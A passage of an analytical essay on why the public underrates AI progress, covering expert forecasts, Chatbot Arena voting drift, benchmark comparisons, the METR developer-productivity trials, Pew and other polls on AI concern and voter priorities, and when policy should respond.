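The public's estimates of AI progress are seven years behind the experts' and about ten years behind what the models can do. Using expert opinion as the standard therefore understates the public's error and leaves out the experts' own error entirely.

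The experts could have made a better forecast with the data already available. With *β* at 0.6, METR's estimate of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview implies an 80% horizon of a little over three hours. Reaching eight hours would take about 1.3 more doublings, or less than six months at the pace METR had measured since 2023. A median forecast of 2030 makes sense only if the experts expected progress to slow sharply, doubted METR's measurements or had not been following them. It was reasonable to doubt measurements of horizons that long, but that doubt could have justified expecting faster progress as well as slower.

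Cotra knew the data well, and her January forecast of 24 hours for the end of 2026 was much closer than the LEAP experts', but it was still too low.

Forecasts also varied widely around the medians. Murphy and colleagues report that about half of the spread in LEAP's expert forecasts comes from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. Some panellists must have given early dates a fair chance. Even so, the vast majority of forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' warnings of imminent superintelligence. Superforecasters predicted faster progress than experts on METR's measure, but in an earlier round of LEAP, experts tended to predict more progress when the two groups disagreed.

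All of this evidence comes from software and mathematics, where AI has advanced fastest. Several of LEAP's forecasts about drugs and self-driving cars won't be settled for years, and experts may have been too optimistic about some of them.

### Forecasts of AI use

LEAP's experts also expect more use of AI at work than the public does. Aigazine reports that they expect generative AI to assist 18% of US working hours by 2030, up from 4.1% when the panel made its forecast. The public expects 10%. Stanford HAI, a widely read source, gives the experts' figure as 18% in the main text of its chapter but as 80% in the highlights. The 80% must be wrong, because Stanford HAI also puts the experts only 8.2 points above the public.

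The public expects a little over half as much use as experts do, though the wrong number would make it seem like an eighth. Both groups expect use to grow rapidly, experts by a factor of about 4.4 and the public by about 2.4.

*AI Expectations and Outcomes* compares the AI use that US firms told the Census Bureau they expected with their actual use between 2023 and 2026. Firms adopted AI more slowly than they expected at first, then briefly faster, and recently at about the rate they had predicted. A firm can forecast its own use accurately without knowing much about what the newest models can do, because it can base the forecast on its budgets and staff and check it against a new result every few months.

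## Explaining why people miss or underrate improvement

Most Americans rate today's AI highly on at least some tasks. Yet users have accused almost every popular chatbot of getting "dumber", and the public expects much less of AI by 2030 than specialists do. A single cause is unlikely to explain both the complaints and the low forecasts. Five explanations are common: people's standards rise, they use old or free models, the gains are concentrated in technical work, style impresses people more than ability, and people underestimate exponential growth. Some of these would make people dissatisfied without making their beliefs out of date, so not all of them would produce a perception lag.

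### Rising standards

If people judge AI answers against the best they have come to expect, an answer that pleased them in 2023 may disappoint them in 2024. When users complain that a model has got worse, the model could have declined or they could have become harder to please. Models do sometimes change. Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou showed in 2024 that the model behind ChatGPT behaved differently in June 2023 than it had in March.

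Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, separated the two explanations using votes from Chatbot Arena. Visitors to this public website write a prompt, see answers from two models, and vote for the better answer, a tie, or both being bad before they learn the models' names. Chen and colleagues analysed 1,260,967 votes, cast between May 2023 and August 2024, on pairs of models that did not change in that time. Some were dated versions that companies had promised not to change, and others had weights that anyone could download.

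Their method rests on a simple model of a vote. Let *q*₁ and *q*₂ be the quality of the two answers as the voter sees them, and let *r* be the lowest quality she accepts. She votes "both are bad" when

max(*q*₁, *q*₂) < *r*

Suppose the answers are worth 6 and 5 to her. If *r* is 5.5, she picks the first. If *r* rises to 6.5, she rejects both, although she would still rank the first above the second. Pickier voters should therefore reject more pairs without changing their minds about which model is stronger. If only the stronger model had got worse, it would also have won fewer of the pairs that voters didn't reject.

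To measure the drift, Chen and colleagues compared each pair only with itself:

chance of "both are bad" = *α* + *β* × months since May 2023

Each pair has its own *α*, which accounts for how good its two models are, so *β* measures how verdicts on the same pair changed over time. The estimate for *β* was 1.71 percentage points a month, compared with an average rejection rate of 17.1%. The rejection rate rose for all fourteen pairs that had plenty of votes in both years, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. The stronger model's share of decisive votes fell in the first months of the data, when there were few votes, but stayed flat at about two-thirds during 2024.

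Harder questions don't seem to fully explain the increase in rejections, because the rate rose by 1.30 points a month even on easy, single-message prompts in English. This comparison relies on difficulty labels, since the records don't include the prompts themselves. Individual voters, identified by network address, also became harsher over time. First-time voters were harsher by 1.25 points for each month later they arrived, so people seem to form their standards partly outside the site. Seeing a strong model in the previous round did not make the next verdict harsher, which suggests that standards shift gradually.

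The models on the site improved a great deal over the same period. An average model from August 2024 would be expected to score about 78% against an average one from May 2023. Yet visitors rejected both answers in 19.4% of all votes at the start and 20.6% at the end. Someone who judged progress by the rejection rate would have concluded that AI had stalled.

Rising standards have been well measured as a cause of complaints, but it is doubtful that they cause a perception lag. An Arena voter who expects more from AI has probably noticed that better AI exists, so her beliefs may be up to date. The Arena data are also limited, because voters chose to spend time comparing models and the data stop in August 2024. One could test for rising standards by showing someone an old answer and a new one without labels. If her standards have risen, she will prefer the new answer but may still call both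 poor.

### Shifting baselines

Climate researchers have studied a related effect. In *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019) used 2.18 billion US tweets to study which temperatures people thought worth mentioning. People commented more on temperatures that were unusual for the place and season, but this extra comment declined as they experienced those temperatures repeatedly. Unusual cold no longer drew extra comment after it had recurred at the same time of year for more than five years. People seemed to compare the weather with what they had experienced two to eight years earlier.

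Moore and colleagues also measured the mood of tweets that did not mention the weather. Extreme temperatures still worsened mood after people had stopped remarking on them, so people had got used to the weather without suffering less from it. In projections for a high-emissions future, temperatures rose far above a fixed historical baseline but stayed only slightly above the moving baseline. In about a quarter of years, the weather would be cooler than people expected.

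A moving baseline could hide progress in AI in the same way. If capability doubles every seven months, someone who always compares new models with those of six months earlier sees the same 1.8-fold gain every time. She can still feel that little is happening, even if she knows exactly what the latest model can do. This differs from a perception lag, which makes people underestimate what AI can do now rather than how much it has improved.

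Nobody has measured how quickly people's baseline for AI shifts. If it took two to eight years to shift, as it does for weather, people in late 2026 would be comparing today's models with GPT-4o or something older, and progress would look very large. The Arena votes suggest that the baseline shifts faster, since verdicts drifted within months. However, the votes measure satisfaction, while the weather study by Moore and colleagues measured what people found remarkable.

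### Old and free models

In April 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a member of OpenAI's founding team, argued that the gap in people's understanding of AI was growing because they used different products. Many had tried the free version of ChatGPT the year before and let it shape their views too much. They shared videos of its voice mode failing at simple questions, such as whether to walk or drive to a car wash. Others paid for agents such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, and watched them finish programming work that would normally take days or weeks. Karpathy thought each group was describing its own product accurately.

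Willison (2026), who quotes Karpathy's argument on his blog, points out that the voice mode was running on a much older and weaker model than people would expect. When asked, it gave April 2024 as its knowledge cutoff. Anyone who judged AI by talking to it in April 2026 was judging a model roughly two years old, and would have had no reason to suspect this because they had used the product that day.

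*Silent Sirens* (2026) summarises issue 438 of *Import AI*, the newsletter of Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. Clark had used Claude Code to build a predator-prey simulation in five minutes, a task that would have taken weeks a decade earlier. He expected that by summer 2026 people who worked with frontier AI and people who didn't would be living in parallel worlds, barely able to recognise each other's economic reality. He also expected agents to do more of their work with other agents, out of human sight. If so, even people with the best models would miss much of what was going on.

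Sacher and colleagues' August 2026 survey partly tests this prediction. Anthropic's staff reported much larger time savings from AI than other workers did, which fits Clark's picture of diverging experience. But the two groups broadly agreed about what AI could already do.

There is little public data on which models people use, and companies' counts of weekly users don't show it. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) describes GPT-5-mini, the smallest model of its generation, as the default for free ChatGPT users at the time of the study. In a survey of social scientists in early 2026, 81% had used generative AI in their research, but only 20% used a coding agent more than once a week. The respondents chose to take part because the subject interested them, so the share among all social scientists was probably lower.

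Many people use models weaker than the frontier. It is less certain that this lowers their opinion of frontier AI, because people who pay for the best models probably expected more from AI in the first place. Researchers could test this by giving a random half of a group of free users a frontier agent for a month, then asking the whole group what AI can do. Karpathy relays a suggestion that OpenClaw caused such a stir because it was many non-technical people's first experience of the latest agents. This fits the explanation, but it is an anecdote. If weaker models are the cause, people's opinions should change quickly when they use a current frontier model to retry a task that failed before.

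### Gains concentrated in technical work

Karpathy also argued that even someone paying $200 a month may not notice much improvement if she uses AI for searching, writing and advice. Part of the reason is that reinforcement learning favours work a program can check. AI companies also earn more from business uses such as programming, so they assign more staff to improving those uses.

*HelpBench* (Meiklejohn, Consolvo and colleagues, 2026) tested AI models on advice that ordinary people often need, using 450 questions adapted from Reddit posts about digital privacy, safety and security. Typical questions were how to recover a locked account, whether an email is a scam, or whether an abuser could be tracking someone's device. Experts wrote a separate marking scheme for each question, with points for including correct information and for avoiding harmful statements. Each of 18 models answered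 every question five times, and an AI judge marked the answers using these schemes.

The average score was 82%, and newer versions were hardly better than older ones. Scores changed by −3% to +2% between versions of the same model family and size, except for Alibaba's Qwen, which improved by 16% from a low starting point. One response in ten scored below 65%, so there was still plenty of room to improve.

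Set beside METR's results, these scores show how uneven progress can be:

| Model | METR time horizon | HelpBench score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 87% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 84% |

The model with a time horizon about five times as long gave slightly worse advice. The comparison is rough because the models come from different companies and because Meiklejohn and colleagues used chat versions where they could, which may differ from the versions METR tested. Even so, someone who switched to the model with the longer horizon and asked only about hacked accounts would have had no reason to think AI had advanced.

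HelpBench may miss some improvement. Its marking schemes give credit only for points the experts thought of, so a model gets nothing extra for adding something new and useful. The AI judge's scores correlated strongly with the experts' (0.85 overall), but less strongly on matters such as tone. The benchmark also covers a narrow set of questions and none of the models released in late 2026. It can't establish that everyday uses in general have stagnated.

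The results also limit how much the use of free models can explain why people underrate improvement. Claude Opus 4.6 and the smaller Sonnet 4.6 scored within 1% of each other, and two sizes of Gemini within 2%. On questions like these, people can get a fairly accurate idea of a larger model's answers from a smaller one. They are misled only if they assume that the larger model is no better at other tasks.

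A person who says that AI has not improved may be right about her own tasks. If tests of those tasks also show little change, AI has probably improved mainly at other tasks. A more expensive subscription won't change her view, but watching an agent do a job from another field might. No study cited here has measured how often people generalise from their own tasks to AI as a whole. The respondents who told Anthropic that AI was better at research than at service and support did at least distinguish between tasks.

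### Style and ability

People can tell at once whether an answer is warm, long-winded or pompous, but checking whether it is right takes time and often expertise. A more capable model can therefore make a worse impression if its style changes.

In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026), GPT-3.5 scored higher than the newer GPT-4o. Professional writers composed hundreds of conversations about everyday matters, such as fixing a printer or choosing a car. The models received each conversation up to some point and wrote the next message. Five people then rated how closely each model's message matched the writer's in content and style, without knowing which was which. They also judged whether the model's message was a reasonable reply.

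This is weaker evidence of a preference for GPT-3.5 than it appears. The raters scored how closely each model resembled a human writer, and were never asked to choose between the two. Their instructions capped the content score at 3 out of 5 if the model's message was wordier or more detailed than the writer's. When Subasic and colleagues looked into the result using 60 messages, evaluators found GPT-4o more verbose and less engaging. Raters following the instructions would have marked down that verbosity even if they had liked it. All the real models scored above 80% on whether their replies were reasonable, with little difference between them.

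Another result from the same work is better evidence that style can change separately from ability. Subasic and colleagues trained an older model, Llama 3.1, on some of the writers' conversations. Its scores for content and style rose by about 40%, to roughly the level of GPT-5, while its core abilities stayed about the same. Someone who judged models by how naturally they chatted could have mistaken this for a whole generation of progress.

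The protests over GPT-4o are a case of users believing that newer models were worse. When OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would retire the model, thousands of people objected under the hashtag #keep4o, many saying its successors were cold and had lost their empathy. Keeman and Keeman tested this claim with 14 scripted conversations on subjects such as grief, panic attacks and loneliness. They ran each conversation five times on each of GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, and had an AI judge score all 2,100 replies.

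| Quality, scored out of 10 | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Detecting a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

The differences in empathy were small enough to be due to chance, but those in the other two rows were not. Early in a conversation with a child who was self-harming, GPT-4o scored only 3.6 for detecting the crisis, while GPT-5-mini never fell below 7.8. Keeman and Keeman conclude that users had noticed a real change but misidentified it. The newer model was better at detecting danger and more likely to give advice that should come from a professional.

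That explanation is plausible, but the study can't confirm it. No users rated the replies, and the AI judge may not detect the warmth that users missed. Keeman and Keeman cite research in which apologetic wording strongly swayed AI judges' assessments of safety. They also tested the models through OpenAI's programming interface, with the same short instructions for each, and the models may have behaved differently inside ChatGPT. Many of the protesters had also become attached to GPT-4o, and a replacement could upset them however well it performed.

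If style is the cause, people's opinions should change when someone rewrites the same answer in a different tone or at a different length, whereas opinions based on correctness should stay the same.

### Poor intuition for exponential growth

In 1975 the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people tables and graphs of exponentially growing numbers and asked them to continue the series by intuition. Often, two-thirds of the participants gave answers below a tenth of the correct value. Neither instructions about exponential growth nor everyday experience of things that grow improved the answers. In 1978 Wagenaar and his colleague Timmers reported that seeing more points from the series didn't help either.

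One way to go wrong is to continue the most recent increase in a straight line. Suppose a time horizon doubles every four months and has just risen from 8 to 16 hours. Someone who expects another 8 hours every four months will be far too low within a year:

| Months from now | Straight-line forecast | If doubling continues | Forecast as a share of the true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 24 hours | 32 hours | 75% |
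| 12 | 40 hours | 128 hours | 31% |
| 24 | 64 hours | 1,024 hours | 6% |

Joris Lammers, Jan Crusius and Anne Gast studied the bias in late March 2020, as COVID-19 spread through the United States. They found that Americans tended to think cases were growing linearly. Prompting people to avoid this mistake raised both their estimates and their support for social distancing.

In experiments published the same year, Martin Schonger and Daniela Sele found that people made smaller errors when they read about doubling times instead of growth rates. The typical participant correctly judged the benefit of slowing an epidemic when it was expressed as time gained instead of cases avoided. This is another reason to describe a perception lag in months.

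The bias is well established, but its role in beliefs about AI is conjecture. It affects forecasts most directly, so it could help explain the expectations gap. It could also affect beliefs about the present if someone who last looked at AI a year ago assumes it has since improved by what feels like a normal year's amount. But a low forecast may have a better basis, since many exponential trends level off and a forecaster who understands exponential growth can still expect this one to do the same.

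An experiment could test whether people underestimate AI progress because they misjudge exponential growth or because they are sceptical about AI. Researchers would show one group METR's time horizons with their real labels and another group the same numbers labelled as something else, such as bacteria in a dish. If both groups forecast equally badly, poor intuition about exponential growth is the likely cause. If only the first group's forecasts are too low, people are doubting AI progress for some other reason.

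### Developers who felt faster than they were

METR's 2025 trial is the best-known evidence that people can also overrate AI. METR recruited 16 experienced developers from major open-source projects, who supplied 246 tasks from their own to-do lists, most of which took an hour or two. The developers first estimated how long each task would take with and without AI. METR then randomly allowed or barred AI on each task.

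With AI, tasks took 19% longer (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and after finishing they still believed it had cut it by 20%.

The slowdown may not apply to other people, because these developers knew their projects very well, which left AI less to add, and Willison notes that their experience with AI tools varied. The size of their misjudgement is more relevant here than the slowdown. They were experts in the work and had just done it, yet on average they wrongly believed AI had saved them time. Perhaps they were judging effort instead of minutes, since waiting for a model to write code is less tiring than writing it, but the trial did not test that explanation.

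The follow-up included ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. METR published these estimates in February 2026:

| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Developers in the 2025 trial | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Ten of the same developers, later | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| New developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

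Both later intervals include zero effect. METR thinks the true saving was probably larger, because 30–50% of the developers held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One admitted to avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have deterred some people. Developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to record their time.

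METR's reasoning has a weak point, because the missing tasks are the ones on which developers expected AI to help most, and the first trial showed that such expectations can be badly wrong. The estimate is too low only if developers were at least roughly right about those tasks. They probably were if they expected a job to take 2 hours instead of 20, but this is less likely for smaller differences. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) estimates a speedup of 6% across the whole sample, much lower than developers reported, and about 20% under assumptions that deliberately favour AI.

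The developers in the trial overrated how much AI helped them. The trial doesn't show that they overrated what AI could do when tested, and a person can overrate AI's help with their own work while underrating what the most advanced systems can do. A manager can detect this error by asking staff to estimate how much time AI saves or adds, then timing similar tasks with and without it. Raising everyone's estimates of AI by a standard amount to correct for a perception lag would make this error worse.

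### How well the evidence supports each cause

| Cause | What researchers have measured | What remains conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| Rising standards | Voters on one site became harsher towards unchanged models | Whether the general public did the same, and whether it has continued since August 2024 |
| Shifting baselines | People stop remarking on unusual weather within years | How quickly the baseline moves for AI |
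| Old and free models | Little beyond examples of popular products running on weaker models | Whether using them lowers people's opinion of frontier AI |
| Gains in technical work | Scores on one kind of everyday advice barely moved between versions | Whether people generalise from their own tasks |
| Style | Training on human dialogue raised an older model's conversation scores to about GPT-5's level | Whether style outweighs ability in people's overall view of AI |
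| Exponential growth | People underestimate it in number series and epidemics | Whether it explains low forecasts for AI |
| Feeling faster | Developers misjudged the effect of early-2025 tools by about 39 percentage points | How large the error is with current tools |

The best-measured causes mostly explain why people are dissatisfied with AI or unimpressed by its progress. Old models and narrow experience are the most likely causes of out-of-date beliefs about what AI can do, but the evidence that they change anyone's beliefs is the most limited. Researchers could fill much of this gap at little cost by adding questions to surveys about AI's abilities, asking which AI product respondents last used, whether they paid for it and what they used it for.

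## Reading polls on public concern

It seems natural that people who underrate AI would worry about it less, and Lovely's argument that hidden progress delays the response to risk partly depends on this. If he is right, concern should grow as models improve and people catch up with them. Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, has asked about this since 2021. Its question is whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, give the results for US adults:

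| Survey | More concerned | Equally concerned and excited | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Concern jumped once, and the survey dates in Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) show that the jump came some time after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Concern was still at 38% in the December 2022 survey, about two weeks after the release. It rose by 14 points over the next seven or eight months, mostly because fewer people felt equally concerned and excited. The 2021 survey described AI in different words, but the 2022 and 2023 surveys used the same question, so a change in wording can't explain the jump.

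Public concern about AI has hardly changed since 2023. The latest survey has a margin of error of 1.8 points, so a change between two surveys with that margin would have to exceed about 2.5 points to be distinguishable from chance. Over the same three years, the longest time horizon METR had estimated rose more than 250-fold, from a few minutes to at least 16 hours, while the share of Americans who were mainly concerned was 52% at both the start and the end.

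### Why concern stayed flat

The Anthropic and Quinnipiac surveys suggest that many people had noticed AI's progress, so this pattern is less likely to be the result of a large perception lag, which would have left people with no new reason to worry. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of US adults who had heard a lot about chatbots rose from 28% in August 2024 to 44% in February 2026. Concern did not rise over that period. People may still have underestimated how far AI had come.

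Perhaps concern responds to events people experience themselves. Anyone could try ChatGPT in 2023, while many later gains were in technical work that most people never see. This explanation fits the timing, but a single jump is weak evidence for any theory, and those months also brought GPT-4 and heavy news coverage.

Pew's question may also be too coarse to detect a change. Suppose a respondent has a level of worry *w* and a level of excitement *e*, each out of 10, and calls herself "more concerned" when

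*w* − *e* > *m*

where *m* is the smallest difference she would notice. Take *m* as 2. If her worry goes from 6 to 9 while her excitement stays at 3, she gives the same answer both times. If she starts with 5 for worry and 4 for excitement, and both rise by three points, she still answers "equally". The question can therefore miss worry that deepens among people who are already concerned, and worry that grows along with excitement. It is less likely to miss a general rise in worry alone, which would push some of the "equally" group over the line. That group has stayed between 36% and 38% since 2023. Pollsters could check for hidden changes by asking people to score their worry and excitement separately.

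Distrust may keep concern high whatever the models can do. Gottfried and colleagues found that 67% of adults had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024, and about six in ten were not confident that companies would develop it responsibly. But some of this distrust seems to depend on who is in power. Between 2024 and 2026, as the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican, the share lacking confidence in the government rose by 20 points to 74% among Democrats and fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans. Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025), in *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*, found that concern was also related to people's trust in science, their gender, and whether they favoured precaution or unrestricted innovation, none of which depends on what the latest model can do.

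### Young adults and jobs

Overall concern stayed flat between 2023 and 2026, but it rose from 42% to 55% among adults under 30 and fell from 59% to 47% among those aged 50 to 64. The share of adults who thought AI would lead to fewer jobs in the US over the next 20 years rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026.

McClain and Park give both results by age, and they line up closely:

| Age | Expect fewer jobs, 2024 to 2026 | More concerned than excited, 2024 to 2026 |
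|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 61% to 73% (+12) | 39% to 55% (+16) |
| 30–49 | 66% to 74% (+8) | 47% to 51% (+4) |
| 65 and over | 58% to 63% (+5) | 59% to 59% (0) |
| 50–64 | 69% to 72% (+3) | 56% to 47% (−9) |

The more an age group came to expect job losses, the more its concern rose. With only four groups, this could be a coincidence, and it doesn't establish which belief influenced the other. This pattern is still the best sign in the Pew data that changes in concern are related to jobs. Jobs can't explain all of the concern, though, because people over 65 are the most concerned group and the least likely to expect job losses.

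Young adults also have more immediate reasons to worry. *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) cites an August survey in which more than a quarter of young adults said they had lost a job to AI or knew someone who had. They may have been wrong about the cause, but a friend's lost job could raise concern without any news about AI capability.

Polls disagree on whether young people are more pessimistic than older people about AI's effect on jobs. CBS News (2026) reported in May that younger people were somewhat less likely than older ones to expect AI to reduce jobs, and suggested that this was because they knew AI better. Quinnipiac University found in March that Gen Z was the most pessimistic generation, and Pew found in June that under-30s were about as likely as people aged 30 to 64 to expect fewer jobs. People can expect job losses and still think AI is capable and useful.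 In the October index that Berkowitz reports, people who thought AI would speed up economic growth outnumbered those who disagreed by 10 points, but people who thought it would create more jobs were outnumbered by about 30 points.

### Workers who expect to lose their jobs to AI

For a paper presented at a National Bureau of Economic Research conference, Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026), in *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, asked US workers to put a number on their fear. Respondents gave the chance, from 0 to 100%, that they would lose their job to generative AI within two years. The survey reached about 25,000 people in six rounds between December 2024 and March 2026, but only the last round put this question to all workers. (The four rounds before it asked only people who used AI at work.)

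The average answer was 20%, with 25% among workers who used AI in their jobs and 18% among those who didn't. The 18% average hides a split among the non-users, 53% of whom put their risk below 5%. If that 53% averaged 2%, the other non-users must have averaged about 36%.

To judge whether 20% is high, it helps to know how often people lose jobs for any reason. Hartley and colleagues cite a rate of 16% a year. Over two years that compounds to 1 − 0.84², or about 29%, so workers were in effect predicting that AI alone would cause about two-thirds as many job losses as all causes normally do. (The paper's conclusion says that 20% is slightly above the normal two-year rate, which does not fit the 16% it gives earlier.)

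Hartley and colleagues then looked for signs that AI was already eliminating jobs by comparing occupations more and less exposed to AI, before and after ChatGPT's release. Where predicted AI use was ten percentage points higher, job postings fell by an extra 2.7%, which could easily be chance, and the data ruled out an extra fall of more than about 8%. Layoffs showed no significant change. But with a measure of exposure from Anthropic, based largely on how people actually use AI, the extra fall in postings was 11% and statistically significant. Hartley and colleagues give this result less weight because firms already cutting costs may adopt AI most. That objection is fair, but it does not show that the fall had nothing to do with AI.

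So people became afraid before AI had any clear effect on jobs, but that doesn't mean their fear is mistaken. The postings data end in February 2025 and the layoffs data in November 2025, whereas workers surveyed in March 2026 were predicting what would happen by March 2028. Hartley and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether workers are foreseeing real losses or misreading their own experience.

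The same survey offers some support for the idea that people who underrate AI worry less. Among people in the same broad occupation and demographic group, each extra ten hours a week of AI use at work was associated with a 3.2-point higher estimate of the risk. The more fearful half of AI users were also more likely than the less fearful half to use it for programming (17% versus 13%) and less likely to use it for writing (34% versus 49%). Hartley and colleagues suggest that people learn what AI could replace by watching it do central parts of their job. Another possible explanation is that workers who already feel threatened take up AI to protect themselves.

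But heavy users have less negative opinions of AI in general. In a poll by the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) in February and March, 34% of heavy users had a negative view, compared with 47% of light users and 46% of people who didn't use AI. Even among heavy users, only 23% had a positive view. People who like AI presumably use it more, which would explain at least some of the difference. Together, the two surveys suggest that familiarity doesn't simply make people more worried or less worried. For example, a programmer who uses AI all day can think well of it and still expect it to take her job.

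This also makes it risky to infer public concern in other countries from how much people there use AI. Hartley and colleagues found that under 25% of workers used generative AI at work in Italy, Canada and Japan in 2025, compared with about 40% or more in the US, Ireland, the UK and Australia. The job-loss results suggest more worry in the second group, while Annenberg's results suggest less. National differences in unemployment benefits or trust in government could outweigh both effects, so the US figures are a poor basis for assumptions about the public elsewhere.

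### Testing whether information changes concern

Surveys like these can't show how learning more about current AI would affect people's concern, because people who know more also differ in their jobs, politics and liking for technology. Researchers could test this by randomly choosing half of a sample to watch a frontier model carry out a long task, showing the other half something unrelated, and then asking everyone what AI can do and how concerned they are. If the groups differed in their beliefs about capability but not in their concern, the perception lag would have little effect on how worried people are.

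The demonstration would have to be an ordinary piece of work, such as building a small program. A video of an AI breaking into a company would change people's beliefs about danger as well as capability, and researchers could not separate the two. The sample would also have to be fairly large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point change in a share near 52%, each group would need about

*n* = 2 × 0.52 × 0.48 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.05² ≈ 1,570 people

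In the COVID-19 experiment by Lammers, Crusius and Gast, correcting people's sense of how fast cases were growing raised their support for social distancing. That is an encouraging precedent, but it may not carry over to AI. More infections are plainly bad news, whereas a more capable AI model might excite people as much as it worries them, and answers to Pew's question would then stay the same.

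Some concern may also have little to do with current models. Gottfried and colleagues asked people what technology first came to mind when they thought of AI. About three in ten mentioned chatbots, and about one in ten mentioned robots or science fiction. A Minnesota truck driver interviewed for Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) pictured driverless trucks running day and night on his local interstate and brought up the film *Terminator*. He could be just as worried even if his knowledge of what AI can do were years out of date.

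### Concern, priority and willingness to act

Someone can worry about AI, care more about the price of food, and do nothing about either. Polls that measure worry about AI are often cited in arguments about how high a priority it is for people or whether they act on it.

Many US adults say they are worried about AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 US adults from late September in which 64% said AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to Fortune, and about as many said this about protecting workers. Only about half said it about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China.

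"Too fast" is a judgement about what is desirable and doesn't show how fast people think AI is moving. Someone who underrates the models can still want them to slow down. The share who choose "too fast" also depends on which other answers the poll offers. In Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), 63% chose "too quickly" in February, almost the same as AP-NORC's figure, but 16% chose "not sure". Without them, Pew's figure would have been 75%. YouGov (2026) cites a May poll with 71%. These figures don't show that concern has fallen.

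The gap between parties also varies from poll to poll. In the AP-NORC poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said AI was moving too fast, while YouGov's figures from around the start of June were 71% and 66%. The issue may have become more partisan over the summer, as President Trump opposed a slowdown, but two polls with different methods can't establish that.

Far fewer people treat AI as a voting priority than say they are concerned about it. *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports another AP-NORC poll, taken from October 8 to 12, in which 85% of people counted the economy among the issues that mattered most to their vote, 84% the cost of living, 69% health care, 64% the war with Iran and 35% AI. *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (Hartig, 2026) also found that 84% of registered voters considered the economy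 very important to their vote. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reports that the economy, health care and the Iran war were also the top issues in Gallup's poll.

Even 35% probably overstates AI's importance to respondents. They could name many issues, and the five shares add up to 337%, so the average respondent named more than three of these five. A limit of three would have removed AI from many people's lists. In Punchbowl News' April survey, *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), senior congressional staff chose the three issues they thought would matter most to voters: 6% chose AI or data centres, and 93% chose inflation and the cost of living. The staff may have underestimated voters' interest in AI, but the difference between 35% and 6% doesn't prove it, because the questions were so different.

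One reason for the low priority may be that people see AI as more of a problem for others than for themselves. Gottfried and colleagues found that 40% expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, but 31% expected a negative effect on themselves. Another reason may be that people already face the costs of housing and medical care.

Willingness to act is harder to measure because supporting a policy in a poll requires no sacrifice. The September Quinnipiac poll reported by EconoTimes did include a drawback, and 86% still supported independent safety standards even if they slowed development. But most respondents would not expect the slowdown to hurt them personally. A tougher test would be to ask whether they would accept higher prices or give up a tool they use at work.

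People seem more willing to resist AI when it affects where they live. In the same Quinnipiac poll, 72% opposed an AI data centre in their community. Gallup found that 30% of registered voters called data-centre construction extremely important to their vote for Congress, compared with 47% for the situation in Iran. But this opposition is ambiguous evidence of concern about AI, because a resident may object to the noise or the electricity demand and have no opinion about frontier models.

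Voters who do care about AI have no obvious party to support. In Labow's figures, 23% trusted the Democrats more to handle AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% said neither could do a good job. In a July survey by Pew Research Center (2026), 51% said they agreed with neither party on AI policy. A candidate could try to win these voters over, but none of these polls shows how many votes that would gain. Pollsters could find out by asking people whether they would abandon an otherwise preferred candidate over that candidate's position on AI.

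## Deciding when to make policy

Governments don't have to wait until the public notices what AI can do, and for some risks waiting would be dangerous. Some harms grow with the number of people and firms using AI, so they arrive no faster than adoption. But a single attacker, or a single model inside one company, can cause other harms even without widespread adoption.

### Which risks wait for diffusion

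Job losses from AI mostly come some time after the capability that causes them. A model that can do an accountant's work displaces no accountants until firms buy it, trust it and reorganise around it, and officials can track this in data on hiring and AI use. But the delay may be short in fields such as software, and retraining programmes take years to set up, so governments may need to start preparing well before the losses appear.

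Misuse by a few people hardly waits at all. Suppose each person with access to a model has a small chance *p* of using it to carry out a serious attack. If *n* people have access, then

chance of at least one attack = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

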